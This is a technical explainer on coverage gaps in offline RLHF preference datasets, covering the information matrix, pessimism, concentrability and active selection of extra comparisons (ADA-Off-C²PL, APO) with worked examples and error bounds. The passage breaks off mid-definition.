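# Choosing extra human comparisons to fill coverage gaps in offline RLHF data

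## What is a coverage gap in a preference dataset?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt (a question or an instruction) and marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the judgement together make one comparison. Developers often collect comparisons in bulk before training begins. Such data is called offline because the learning algorithm cannot add to it or change it. An offline dataset has a coverage gap when it contains plenty of evidence about some of the things people want from a response but very little about others that the trained model will need.

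A single comparison shows how a coverage gap can arise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political offices change hands and that a recent source is worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. That judgement records only which response was preferred, but the responses differ in at least three ways: the name, the length and the caveat. Only other comparisons, in which these properties vary separately, can show which of them mattered. If longer answers are nearly always the correct ones too, collecting more comparisons of the same kind will not show whether annotators prefer length or accuracy.

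### From judgements to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. They then fit a reward model, a function that assigns a number to each prompt and response, so that the responses annotators prefer tend to get higher numbers. Finally, they adjust the policy (the language model, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) to earn a high reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

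Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the same paper introduced, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. The loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO still has an implicit reward, which depends on how much more probable a response is under the new policy than under the old one, so sparse data is a problem for DPO too.

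Both routes normally assume the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model of how people choose. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. A reward difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that the annotator picks the better response, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons only provide information about differences in reward.

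Most of the theory adds a second assumption, that the reward is linear:

r(prompt, response) = θᵀφ(prompt, response).

Here φ turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the features, and θ is the preference vector, the unknown weights people give those features in their judgements. For a language model, *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) treats φ as the model's output just before its last layer, and θ as the weights of a final layer fitted to a particular annotator. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, d is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for Mistral 7B. The theory holds φ fixed for convenience, but developers who train real reward models usually let φ change as well.

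With a linear reward, the probability that A beats B is σ(θᵀz), where z = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference between the features of two responses to the same prompt. Estimating θ is therefore a logistic regression on feature differences. A comparison provides information about θ only through z, so if two responses have the same value on some feature, the annotator's choice between them provides no information about that feature's weight.

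### Counting comparisons direction by direction

The standard tool for keeping track of this is the information matrix,

M = (small constant) × I + Σ z zᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the comparisons in the dataset and I is the identity matrix. The first term, the regulariser, is there to keep M invertible. To read M, choose a direction, meaning a vector v of length 1, and compute vᵀMv. Leaving the regulariser aside, this is the sum of (vᵀz)² over the dataset. A comparison whose feature difference has length 1 and points along v adds 1 to the total, a comparison at 45 degrees to v adds one half, and a comparison at right angles adds nothing. So vᵀMv is an effective number of comparisons along v. The eigenvectors of M are d mutually perpendicular directions along which one can keep these tallies separately, and each eigenvalue is the tally for its direction. The direction with the smallest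 eigenvalue is the least-covered direction, along which θ is known worst.

Coverage depends on which pairs the annotators saw. Their answers do not enter M, so a learner can compute what a comparison would add to coverage before anyone has judged it.

For example, suppose a dataset has four features and 304 comparisons, each with a feature difference of length 1. The two responses differ only along the first direction in 100 comparisons, only along the second in another 100, only along the third in another 100, and only along the fourth in the remaining 4. Ignoring the regulariser, M = diag(100, 100, 100, 4). Spreading the same 304 comparisons evenly would have put 76 on each direction. Doubling the dataset in the same proportions gives M = diag(200, 200, 200, 8), so 304 more human judgements raise the entry for the weak direction only from 4 to 8.

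In a logistic regression on closely matched responses, the standard error of a weight is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. This gives a standard error of about 0.2 along each strong direction, where the eigenvalue is 100, and about 1.0 along the weak one, where it is 4. The approximation is crude with four comparisons, but it is adequate here. Liu and colleagues assume that θ has length at most 1, so an error of 1.0 is as large as the largest possible weight. Their bound on the overall error in θ falls as the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of M rises. The number of comparisons appears separately only in a logarithmic term that increases the bound, so a bigger dataset does not improve the bound if the smallest eigenvalue stays the same.

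Eigenvalues can be read as counts only approximately, because some comparisons provide more information than others. A comparison between two closely matched responses provides more than one whose outcome is nearly certain. The proof by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, contains the exact weight, which is p(1 − p) for a comparison that response A wins with probability p. Under the bounds that Liu and colleagues assume, the weight ranges from 0.25 down to about 0.105, so the plain count is right to within a factor of about 2.4. The discrepancy grows quickly with larger reward differences.

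In a real model, a direction like the fourth one may not match any value that a person could name, such as "honesty" or "tone". The directions are eigenvectors of M, which are weighted mixtures of thousands of embedding features determined by the geometry of the data. A matrix built from 304 comparisons has data in at most 304 directions, so with 4,096 features at least 3,792 directions have a count of zero. Most of these are probably harmless, since the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually occupy a low-dimensional part of the space, as Zhu and colleagues remark. A coverage gap is therefore a direction that both has little data (a small eigenvalue) and matters to the policy in training.

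### What a gap does to training

Suppose that in the four-direction example the true weight on the fourth direction is −0.5, so responses that score high on it are somewhat worse. Under the BTL model, an annotator comparing two responses one unit apart along this direction picks the worse one about 38% of the time. With only four comparisons, there is about a 15% chance that three or four favor the worse response, and about a 33% chance of an even split, which leaves the estimated weight at zero. The learner therefore estimates the wrong sign or a weight of zero in nearly half of such datasets. Doubling the dataset lowers this to about 35%. With 100 comparisons along a direction, the majority favors the worse response less than 1% of the time.

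Training moves the policy towards responses with a high estimated reward. The estimate tends to be highest where its error is large and favourable, which is in the directions with the least data. The policy therefore drifts towards responses whose reward is poorly known, and noise in the estimate does more harm than it would if the policy chose responses at random. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, describe the underlying problem as distribution shift, meaning that the optimised policy's responses no longer resemble those on which the reward model was fitted. They list reward over-optimisation among the consequences. Zhu and colleagues connect their theory to the earlier finding by Gao and colleagues (2022) that the true reward first rises during policy training and then falls.

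Zhu and colleagues also construct a tiny problem in which the damage never goes away. It has one prompt, four possible responses, and true weights θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only one that gives information about the first feature. The annotator has about a 27% chance of preferring response 2 in that comparison, even though its reward is a full unit lower. If that happens, the fitted weight on the first feature is positive, and a policy that simply maximises the estimated reward chooses response 1 or 2. Either choice earns at least 1.0 less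 reward than response 4, the best available. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected suboptimality gap (the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the learned policy) is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. A million more comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would not help, because they give no information about the first feature. This example is extreme, and in a real dataset coverage of the weak direction usually grows along with the rest, but slowly, as in the step from 4 to 8.

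### Pessimism

The main remedy that theory offers for fixed data is pessimism. Instead of ranking policies by their estimated reward, the learner considers every preference vector that is still plausible given the data, and scores each policy by the lowest reward that any of these vectors would give it. In the linear model the minimisation has a simple solution. Write f for the average feature vector of the responses that a policy chooses, measured from some reference point such as the most common feature vector in the data. The score is

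θ̂ᵀf − c × √(fᵀM⁻¹f),

where θ̂ is the estimated preference vector and c sets how cautious the learner is. The first term is the ordinary estimate. The second is a penalty, and because it contains the inverse of M, it is large in directions with few comparisons.

In the four-direction example, the penalty for a policy one unit out is c/√100, or 0.1c, along a strong direction and c/√4, or 0.5c, along the weak direction. If the first policy has an estimated reward of 0.5 and the second 0.8, a learner that uses only the estimated rewards picks the second. With c = 1, subtracting the penalties gives pessimistic scores of 0.4 and 0.3, so the pessimistic learner picks the first.

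The pessimistic learner's choice is clearly right if the true weight on the fourth direction is −0.5. If the weight is 0.8, the learner gives up 0.3 of reward and has no way to detect this. Pessimism changes how the learner acts on a gap but does not change M.

With pessimism, the learner succeeds in the four-response problem, and Zhu and colleagues prove that its suboptimality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Pessimism works here because the best response lies entirely along the second feature, which the data cover very well, so the learner only needs to avoid relying on the first. If the best response had depended on the first feature, pessimism would not have led the learner to it.

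Algorithms for large models rarely compute this penalty directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF already acts as a form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near the responses that the data cover, and Rafailov and colleagues justify it in similar terms. However, the KL penalty penalises distance from the starting model whether or not the comparisons cover the responses the policy moves towards. An explicit pessimistic step also may not be needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for a policy that simply follows its estimates, and lists as an advantage that this avoids the computationally demanding optimisation that pessimism requires at every step. Coverage still matters in that paper, whose analysis of offline data begins by defining a coverage coefficient for the dataset.

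### The concentrability coefficient

These are called concentrability coefficients, and they measure the mismatch between what the data cover and what a policy does. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which discusses reinforcement learning in general, a small coefficient means the data adequately cover the best policy's behaviour, a large one means important regions are under-represented, and an infinite one means improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

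In the linear setting, Zhu and colleagues compute the coefficient from the average feature vector f of the best policy. It is √(fᵀΣ⁻¹f), where Σ is the information matrix divided by the number of comparisons n. If the best policy in the four-direction example lies one unit out along a strong direction, the coefficient is √(304/100), about 1.7. If it lies one unit out along the weak direction, the coefficient is √(304/4), about 8.7. Their guarantee for the pessimistic learner is, up to constants and a confidence term,

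suboptimality gap ≤ √(d/n) × concentrability coefficient.

Doubling the dataset in the same proportions shrinks the first factor by about 29% but does not change the second, because Σ depends only on the proportions. Changing the second factor requires collecting a different mix of comparisons.

In the worst case, pessimism is already about as good as an offline method can be in this model. Zhu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound: for every offline method, there is a problem within a given limit on the coefficient where the suboptimality gap is at least a constant times the same product. This result requires more than six features and enough data. The remaining gap is therefore due to too little information in the data.

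Other papers define concentrability through response probabilities. In the version that Wu and colleagues state, it is the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability that a policy gives a response and the probability that the data-generating model gave it. If the best policy gives a response half the time and the data-generating model gave it one time in a hundred, the coefficient is at least 50. The single-policy form covers only the best policy, while the all-policy form covers every candidate and is far more demanding. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) explains that the all-policy form in effect requires the data to give every possible response some probability, including responses that the best policy would never choose. The paper places DPO among the methods whose guarantees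 depend on this form, and treats that dependence as a sign that a method is prone to over-optimisation.

The two kinds of definition can give very different results. Response 4 in the table above appears in no comparison, so a ratio of probabilities would be infinite for a policy that chooses it. Its coefficient in feature space is close to 1, because we can estimate the weight on its only feature from comparisons between other responses. The linear assumption makes this possible, but if φ describes responses badly, coverage in feature space can look good while the reward of an unseen response remains unknown.

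### Three settings for filling a gap

Papers differ on how much new information the learner may collect to fill a coverage gap. In the purely offline setting it can collect none, so it has to rely on cautious estimates or on data from other sources. Liu and colleagues, for example, pool comparisons from annotators whose preferences look similar.

At the other extreme is online RLHF, where the learner starts with no comparisons and collects them all as it goes. In each round, the policy produces new responses, people compare them, the reward estimate changes, and the next round starts from the updated policy. Comparisons between responses written by the current version of the model are called on-policy comparisons. Offline and online methods handle uncertainty in opposite ways. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025)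 has a training objective for each setting. The offline objective includes a term that discourages responses unlike the data. The online objective reverses that term's sign, which encourages the model to produce unfamiliar responses so that people can judge them. Online RLHF needs a continuing supply of new labels, but according to some theory, this supply makes possible guarantees that fixed data cannot match.

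In the setting between these, which most resembles practice, a developer already has a large preference dataset and can collect a small number of further judgements. The learner chooses a few new comparisons based on the offline data, then fits θ to the old and new data together. A targeted query is a comparison chosen because it should be informative given the existing data. The natural baseline is a random query, drawn without regard to what the dataset covers. Liu and colleagues study this hybrid setting. The 2026 conference version of their work, *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*, calls their algorithm for it ADA-Off-C²PL. According to their analysis, the method helps most when the offline data cover most dimensions well and a few badly, as in diag(100, 100, 100, 4).

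## How does a learner find the comparison that fills the gap?

The information matrix M already holds a tally for every direction, so the learner can look for informative comparisons before anyone has judged them. It starts with a pool of candidates, each made up of a prompt and two responses, and gives every candidate the score

zᵀM⁻¹z,

where z is the feature difference between the two responses. It then asks the annotator about the candidate with the highest score. This is the selection rule of ADA-Off-C²PL. Liu and colleagues write it with a square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

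The same expression appears in the pessimistic penalty, with a policy's average features in place of z. When the expression is large for a response, a pessimistic learner avoids that response, while a learner that can request comparisons asks about it.

Split along the eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of M, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, the score is

(v₁ᵀz)²/λ₁ + … + (v_dᵀz)²/λ_d.

Each term divides the squared length of z along one direction by the effective number of comparisons in that direction, so a candidate scores high if its two responses differ a lot in directions the data barely cover. If the responses are closely matched, the standard error of their estimated reward difference is roughly 2 × √score. The learner therefore selects the pair whose reward difference is estimated least precisely.

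### The loop, step by step

For a single annotator, the algorithm runs as follows. (The full version starts from a matrix that pools several similar annotators.)

1. Compute M from the offline comparisons.
2. Score every candidate and pick the one with the largest zᵀM⁻¹z.
3. Show the annotator the prompt and the two responses, and record the answer.
4. Add z zᵀ to M.
5. Refit θ by regularised logistic regression on the offline comparisons and all the new answers together. An old comparison and a new one count equally in this fit.
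6. Go back to step 2 until the budget of N queries runs out.
7. Average the N estimates of θ. The final policy gives, for each prompt, the response with the highest reward under the averaged θ.

As an example, the dataset with M = diag(100, 100, 100, 4) has a pool of three candidates. The responses in the first differ only along a strong direction, z = (1, 0, 0, 0). Those in the second differ only along the weak direction, z = (0, 0, 0, 1), and those in the third differ along both, z = (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8). The columns of this table give the candidates' scores as the weak eigenvalue grows.

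| Candidate z | Eigenvalue 4 | Eigenvalue 5 | Eigenvalue 16 | Eigenvalue 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.01 |
| (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | 0.164 | 0.132 | 0.044 | 0.01 |

In the first round, the learner asks about (0, 0, 0, 1), which has the top score of 0.25. M becomes diag(100, 100, 100, 5) whatever the annotator answers, and the standard error of the weak weight falls from about 1.0 to about 0.9. If the pool had lacked that candidate, the learner would have asked about the mixed candidate, which would have raised the weak eigenvalue to about 4.64.

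The candidate along the weak direction keeps the top score in every later round until that direction's eigenvalue reaches 100. This takes 96 queries, after which all three candidates tie. Doubling the original dataset used 304 new judgements to raise the same eigenvalue from 4 to 8. The arithmetic is optimistic, however, because the BTL model treats every answer as independent, even if the annotator sees the same pair 96 times. A real annotator would probably repeat the first answer, so in practice the pool needs many different prompts whose response pairs differ along the weak direction.

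The averaging in step 7 uses unequal weights. If θ₁, …, θ_N are the estimates after each query and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the final M, the average is

(d × λ_min × θ_N + θ₁ + … + θ_N) / (d × λ_min + N).

After 12 queries in the example, λ_min is 16 and d × λ_min is 64. The last estimate then has a weight of 65/76, about 86%, and each of the 11 earlier ones has a weight of about 1.3%. The earlier estimates rest on less data, but they keep some weight because the proof bounds the error round by round, and averaging allows those bounds to be added. The final policy applies no pessimistic penalty, unlike the policy that Liu and colleagues derive from offline data alone.

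### The answers do not affect the questions

Step 2 uses only M, and step 4 updates M using only z, so the refitted θ never affects the selection. A learner can therefore loop through steps 2 and 4 without an annotator and list all N queries in advance. Liu and colleagues present the algorithm as alternating between questions and answers, which produces the same list.

A developer can send the whole list to an annotation team at once, and the team can work through it in parallel. But the learner cannot use the answers to change later comparisons. If the first ten answers along the weak direction all agree, the remaining comparisons are the same as if those answers had been split. The list stays valid only while the features φ and the pool stay fixed, so a developer who generates new candidates from a model in training has to recompute it.

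### Optimal experimental design

Statisticians have long studied how to choose measurements before taking them, a field called optimal experimental design. They usually summarise M by a single number and choose the measurements that optimise it. Three of the standard criteria matter here.

D-optimality maximises the determinant of M, which shrinks the volume of the ellipsoid of plausible preference vectors. G-optimality minimises the largest score zᵀM⁻¹z in the pool, which limits the uncertainty in the least certain reward difference. E-optimality maximises the smallest eigenvalue of M.

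The rule in ADA-Off-C²PL is a greedy version of D-optimality. Adding one comparison changes the determinant by a simple factor:

det(M + z zᵀ) = det(M) × (1 + zᵀM⁻¹z).

The candidate with the highest score therefore increases the determinant most. In the example, the determinant starts at 4,000,000. The comparison along the weak direction would raise it by 25%, the mixed one by 16.4% and the one along the strong direction by 1%.

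Greedy selection does not always find the best set of N queries, but it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible value of log det M. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) gets this guarantee from a classical result about functions with diminishing returns. The result applies to log det M because a comparison adds less to it when the learner has already selected similar ones.

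The algorithm also has a stopping rule. It first collects a batch of candidate pairs without querying any of them, and calculates what the determinant would be if it queried each pair once. It then selects queries greedily until the determinant reaches that value, which often takes fewer queries than there are pairs. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with synthetic preferences, it matched or beat versions that queried every pair, while making far fewer queries.

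The score also appears in G-optimality. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that D- and G-optimality have the same solution when a design specifies the share of measurements that each candidate receives. They also showed that, with n comparisons and d features, the best design brings the largest score down to d/n and no design can bring it lower.

This gives a benchmark for the running example, if the pool also offers unit differences along the second and third directions. The best allocation of 304 comparisons would have a largest score of 4/304, or about 0.013. The offline dataset's largest score is 0.25, roughly 19 times that. After 96 targeted queries, the largest score falls to 0.01, which is the optimum of 4/400 for 400 comparisons. But the theorem assumes that the learner designs the whole dataset from scratch. With offline data, most of the comparisons are already fixed,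 so a few queries rarely reach the optimum. After 12 queries, the largest score is still 0.063.

E-optimality seems the natural choice for filling gaps, because the smallest eigenvalue bounds the error in θ. Liu and colleagues say they aim to target the least-covered directions, but their determinant rule doesn't always do so. Suppose the pool contains only z = (2, 0, 0, 0) and z = (0, 0, 0, 0.35). Their determinant-rule scores are 0.04 and about 0.031, so the learner picks the first, whose direction is already well covered, and the smallest eigenvalue stays at 4. Under E-optimality, the learner would pick the second and raise the smallest eigenvalue to 4.12. The determinant rule favors large feature differences in any direction, so it reaches a gap only if the pool contains responses that differ enough along it.

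However, a greedy version of E-optimality has the worse problem that it can't rank candidates when two directions tie for weakest. If M = diag(100, 100, 4, 4), no single comparison can raise the smallest eigenvalue, because a second direction still has a count of 4. A comparison along either weak direction does raise the determinant, so a learner that maximizes the determinant covers one and then the other.

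### Close calls are worth more

All of this treats the eigenvalues of M as counts, which is only approximately right. Suppose the annotator prefers response A with probability p = σ(θᵀz), and let y be 1 if A wins and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is (y − p)z. The Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter, is the variance of this derivative. Since y has variance p(1 − p), one comparison contributes

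p(1 − p) z zᵀ.

The weight falls from 0.25 for an even match to 0.105 at a reward difference of 2 and 0.018 at a difference of 4. At a difference of 4, a learner needs about fourteen answers to get as much information as one answer gives for an even match. Liu, Shi and Sun conclude that a good query combines a large feature difference with an uncertain outcome.

ADA-Off-C²PL omits the weight. This is a modest error as long as no two rewards differ by more than 2, as its analysis assumes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without such a limit, the correction can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards.

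Even within the limit, the weight can change which query is best. Suppose the current estimate is θ̂ = (0.8, 0, 0, 0.4) and the candidates are (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Their unweighted scores are 0.25 and 0.26, so ADA-Off-C²PL would choose (1, 0, 0, 1). But one response in that pair is clearly better on the first feature, and the estimated reward difference is 1.2, so the annotator's choice will mostly reflect a preference that the data already cover. With Fisher weights on both the past comparisons and the candidates, the scores become 0.25 and 0.19, which makes (0, 0, 0, 1) the better query.

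A rule of this kind favours pairs with nearly even predicted odds, but even odds alone are a poor guide. If two responses have identical features, then z = 0 and each is predicted to win with probability 1/2, but the answer contains no information about θ. Predictive entropy, one of the selection scores that Liu, Shi and Sun list, measures how unpredictable the answer is, so it would rank that pair at the top. They also list the posterior variance of the reward difference, which is closely related to zᵀM⁻¹z and is zero for such a pair.

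The learner has to estimate p(1 − p), and the estimate is worst in the gap, where θ̂ is unreliable. Regularisation usually keeps the estimated weight along an uncovered direction near zero, so the learner initially estimates p to be about one half for every comparison along that direction. The weighted and unweighted rules therefore start out behaving similarly and diverge as answers come in.

The weights also slow selection. The learner must wait for answers before it can choose further questions, and it must rebuild the matrix after every refit, because the weights on all past comparisons change. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the unweighted matrix to avoid this rebuilding, since updating that matrix and its inverse with a new comparison takes little computation.

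### Active Preference Optimization

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use a partly weighted rule. Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), starts with no offline data, so every comparison it learns from is one that it chose. In each round it fits θ̂ to the answers so far and builds the matrix

H = (small constant) × I + Σ p̂(1 − p̂) z zᵀ,

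where p̂ is the outcome probability that θ̂ implies for each past comparison. It then asks about the prompt and pair with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z. After N queries it averages all the estimates with equal weights and, like ADA-Off-C²PL, outputs a policy that picks the best response under the average.

APO chooses both responses in a comparison. An earlier method by Mehta and colleagues (2023) chooses one and draws the other at random. Das and colleagues object that a random response will nearly always lose, so the annotator's choice would provide little information.

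APO's own score has a related weakness, because it applies p̂(1 − p̂) to past comparisons but not to the candidate. Suppose the true weight on some feature is 4. Comparing a pair one unit apart on that feature has a nearly certain outcome and adds only 0.018 to H. The score along that direction therefore stays high, and the learner repeats the query. The high score correctly reflects how little has been learned there, but the same query will add little the next time too. A pair half as far apart would provide about 1.5 times as much information because its outcome is less certain, yet APO gives it a quarter of the score.

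This version's choices depend on the answers because H depends on θ̂. But the version that Das and colleagues ran replaces H with the unweighted matrix and computes features with an encoder that does not change during training, so its choices do not depend on the answers. Its rule is the same as ADA-Off-C²PL's, without the offline start. It also keeps the last estimate instead of averaging.

The practical version scores the whole pool, queries the B highest-scoring pairs as a batch, and updates the matrix only afterward. This can waste queries. If the pool contains fifty near-copies of one informative pair, all fifty score high and may end up in the same batch. The learner could avoid this by adding z zᵀ to the matrix after each pick, which would require no extra labels because the update doesn't depend on the answers.

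Das and colleagues also describe a version for preferences that do not follow the BTL model. It keeps every preference function that fits the answers reasonably well and selects the pair on which two of these functions disagree most. It also discards responses that have clearly lost, and drops a prompt once only one response is left. Each answer can remove candidates from the pool, so the answers directly affect which pairs are selected next.

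#### The bound

Das and colleagues prove that the suboptimality gap of APO is, up to a factor for the size of θ and logarithmic terms, at most of order

d × √κ / √N,

where κ is the largest value that 1/(p(1 − p)) can take. They measure the gap on the worst prompt, not on average over prompts.

The proof shows why it makes sense to ask about the highest-scoring pair. At any prompt, the best response and the response that the policy picks form a pair. The learner's error about their reward difference is at most the square root of the pair's score, multiplied by a term for the overall error in θ̂. In each round the learner asked about the highest-scoring pair available, so this pair scored no higher than the one it asked about. Das and colleagues show that the queried scores cannot stay high by switching to the unweighted matrix, which introduces a factor of κ. Each query multiplies the determinant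 of that matrix by one plus the pair's score under that matrix, but the determinant can grow only at a limited rate. Over N rounds the queried scores therefore add up to at most order κ × d × log N, so the average of their square roots is at most of order √(κd/N), up to logarithmic terms. The term for the overall error in θ̂ is of order √d, and multiplying the two gives the bound.

The result describes a rate and is of little use for deciding how many queries to make. If rewards differ by at most 2, κ is about 9.5. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, d√κ/√N falls to 1 only after more than five million queries, even ignoring the constants.

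Das and colleagues also give a negative result for learners that draw prompts uniformly at random. Their example has many prompts, all with the feature difference (1, 0) except one, which has (−1/2, √3/2). A learner with few queries will probably never draw the exceptional prompt. It then fits a preference vector along the first feature only, which ranks the two responses to that prompt in the wrong order.

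With 10,000 prompts and 100 random queries, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the loss on the exceptional prompt is about 9.2. APO would select that prompt by its second query at the latest, because the pair points in a direction with no data. But the loss averaged over all prompts is about 0.001, so the result depends heavily on judging a policy by its worst prompt. The upper bound also doesn't distinguish the two methods here, because the construction needs very large rewards. These make √κ about 10,000, which puts the bound for APO far above any possible loss.

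#### The experiments

The first experiment used film reviews from the IMDb dataset. Das and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on reviews and built a pool of 5,000 comparisons. In place of a human annotator, a sentiment classifier labeled the more positive text in each pair as preferred. They trained one reward model on comparisons that APO selected and another on randomly selected ones. With 5% of the pool (250 comparisons), the APO reward model was more accurate on held-out pairs than the random-selection model was with 40% (2,000). They then trained one policy with a reward model that used 10% of the pool, selected by APO, and another with a reward model that used a random 40%. The APO policy won 60% of the head-to-head comparisons.

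The second experiment used single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B model. A larger reward model, based on Mistral 7B, served as the true reward. APO again gave a more accurate reward model than random selection at budgets of up to 4,000 comparisons, and accuracy improved when the learner split the same budget into 20 batches instead of 5. With the Mistral model as judge, the policy trained on 2,000 comparisons chosen by APO again beat the policy trained on 2,000 random comparisons by 60 to 40.

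Das and colleagues skewed the training pool in this second experiment toward near-ties. They sorted the comparisons by reward difference and drew 4,500 with a difference between −1 and 1, 2,500 between 1 and 3, and only 1,000 above 3, which raised the share of near-ties from about 43% to 56%. They chose this mix to show the value of careful selection, and expected random selection to do badly on it. Both experiments also start from an empty dataset, where almost any direction is a gap. A learner that starts with thousands of offline comparisons has fewer gaps to find, and neither experiment tests whether the rule finds them.

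## How many offline comparisons is one targeted comparison worth in theory?

In the running example, where M = diag(100, 100, 100, 4), one targeted query along the weak direction raises the smallest eigenvalue by 1. The same increase takes four comparisons spread evenly over the four directions, or 76 in the offline dataset's own proportions. Liu and colleagues use this kind of counting to bound the suboptimality gap for a learner that already has offline data.

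The bounds below, from the 2025 version of their paper, are for a single annotator. Pooling several annotators adds a term for the bias from their differences.

### The bound for offline data alone

For the pessimistic policy, Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability the suboptimality gap is at most of order

√d × √(fᵀM⁻¹f), which is itself at most of order √(d/λ_min(M)).

Here f is the best policy's average feature vector, λ_min(M) is the smallest eigenvalue of M, and "of order" hides constants and logarithmic factors.

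The proof starts with the noise in the annotator's answers. Each answer is 0 or 1, while the BTL model predicts only a probability, so every comparison adds a random error to the fit. A standard inequality for sums of such errors shows that their total effect, measured relative to M, is of order √d. The proof then has to convert errors in probabilities into errors in θ. Where the logistic curve is flat, a large error in θ barely changes the probabilities, so the proof divides by the smallest slope the curve can have. This multiplies the bound by κ, the same quantity as in the APO bound. (Liu and colleagues use the letter κ for the reciprocal.) The result is

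√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀM(θ̂ − θ)) ≤ β, with β of order κ√d.

Under this inequality, the error can be large along a direction with a small eigenvalue but must be small along a well-covered one. The estimated reward of any policy is therefore wrong by at most β√(fᵀM⁻¹f), where f is now computed for that policy. If the learner subtracts this amount as its penalty, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true reward. The best policy's score is at most 2β√(fᵀM⁻¹f) below its true reward, because the estimate may be too low by β√(fᵀM⁻¹f) and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The learner picks the policy with the highest score, so the true reward of the policy it picks is below the best policy's by at most 2β√(fᵀM⁻¹f), with f computed for the best policy.

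The version with λ_min(M) is the worst case over f, in which the best policy lies entirely along the least-covered direction. In the example, √d × √(fᵀM⁻¹f) and √(d/λ_min(M)) both equal 1 if the best policy lies one unit out along the weak direction. If it lies one unit out along a strong direction instead, the first expression drops to 0.2 and the second stays at 1.

### The bound after N targeted queries

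After N targeted queries, the gap is at most of order

√d / √(λ_min(M_N) + N/d),

where M_N is the information matrix of the offline comparisons and the N new ones together.

This bound applies to a different policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated reward under the averaged θ, without any penalty. On a given prompt, that policy loses at most the error in the averaged estimate of the reward difference between the best response and the one it picks. The proof bounds this error separately for each estimate in the average. The last estimate is wrong by at most order √(d/λ), where λ = λ_min(M_N). For the N earlier estimates, the proof uses the argument that Das and colleagues use for APO. Each query had the highest score available, and the scores cannot stay high for long, so those N errors add up to at most order d√N.

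The odd-looking weight d × λ_min in the average now has an explanation. With that weight on the last estimate, the total is

(dλ × √(d/λ) + d√N) / (dλ + N) = d(√(dλ) + √N) / (dλ + N) ≤ √2 × d / √(dλ + N),

which is the bound above, apart from the √2. The proof holds for every prompt separately, although Liu and colleagues state the result as an average over prompts.

The new queries count twice in the denominator because they raise λ_min(M_N) and also add the term N/d. In the example, 60 targeted queries make the denominator 64 + 15 = 79, so the bound is √(4/79), or about 0.22, compared with 0.25 from the eigenvalue alone. If the learner can ask about any direction, N queries can raise the smallest eigenvalue by at least about N/d, so the extra term at most doubles the denominator and lowers the bound by at most 29%.

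Without offline data, Liu and colleagues' bound improves on the d/√N rate for APO by a factor of √2 at most, although they present it as an improvement even in that case. Each comparison of length 1 adds 1 to the sum of the d eigenvalues, so after N comparisons the smallest eigenvalue is at most N/d (ignoring the regulariser), and the denominator is at most √(2N/d). But their bound grows in proportion to κ, while the APO bound grows with √κ. With reward differences of up to 2, this alone makes their bound about three times larger, so the benefit has to come from the offline data.

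### Sample imbalance

How far N queries raise the smallest eigenvalue depends on how many directions are weak. Liu and colleagues measure this with a number d*. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest, λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λ_d. Then d* is the smallest whole number for which

λ_(d*+1) − λ₁ ≥ N/d*, rounded up.

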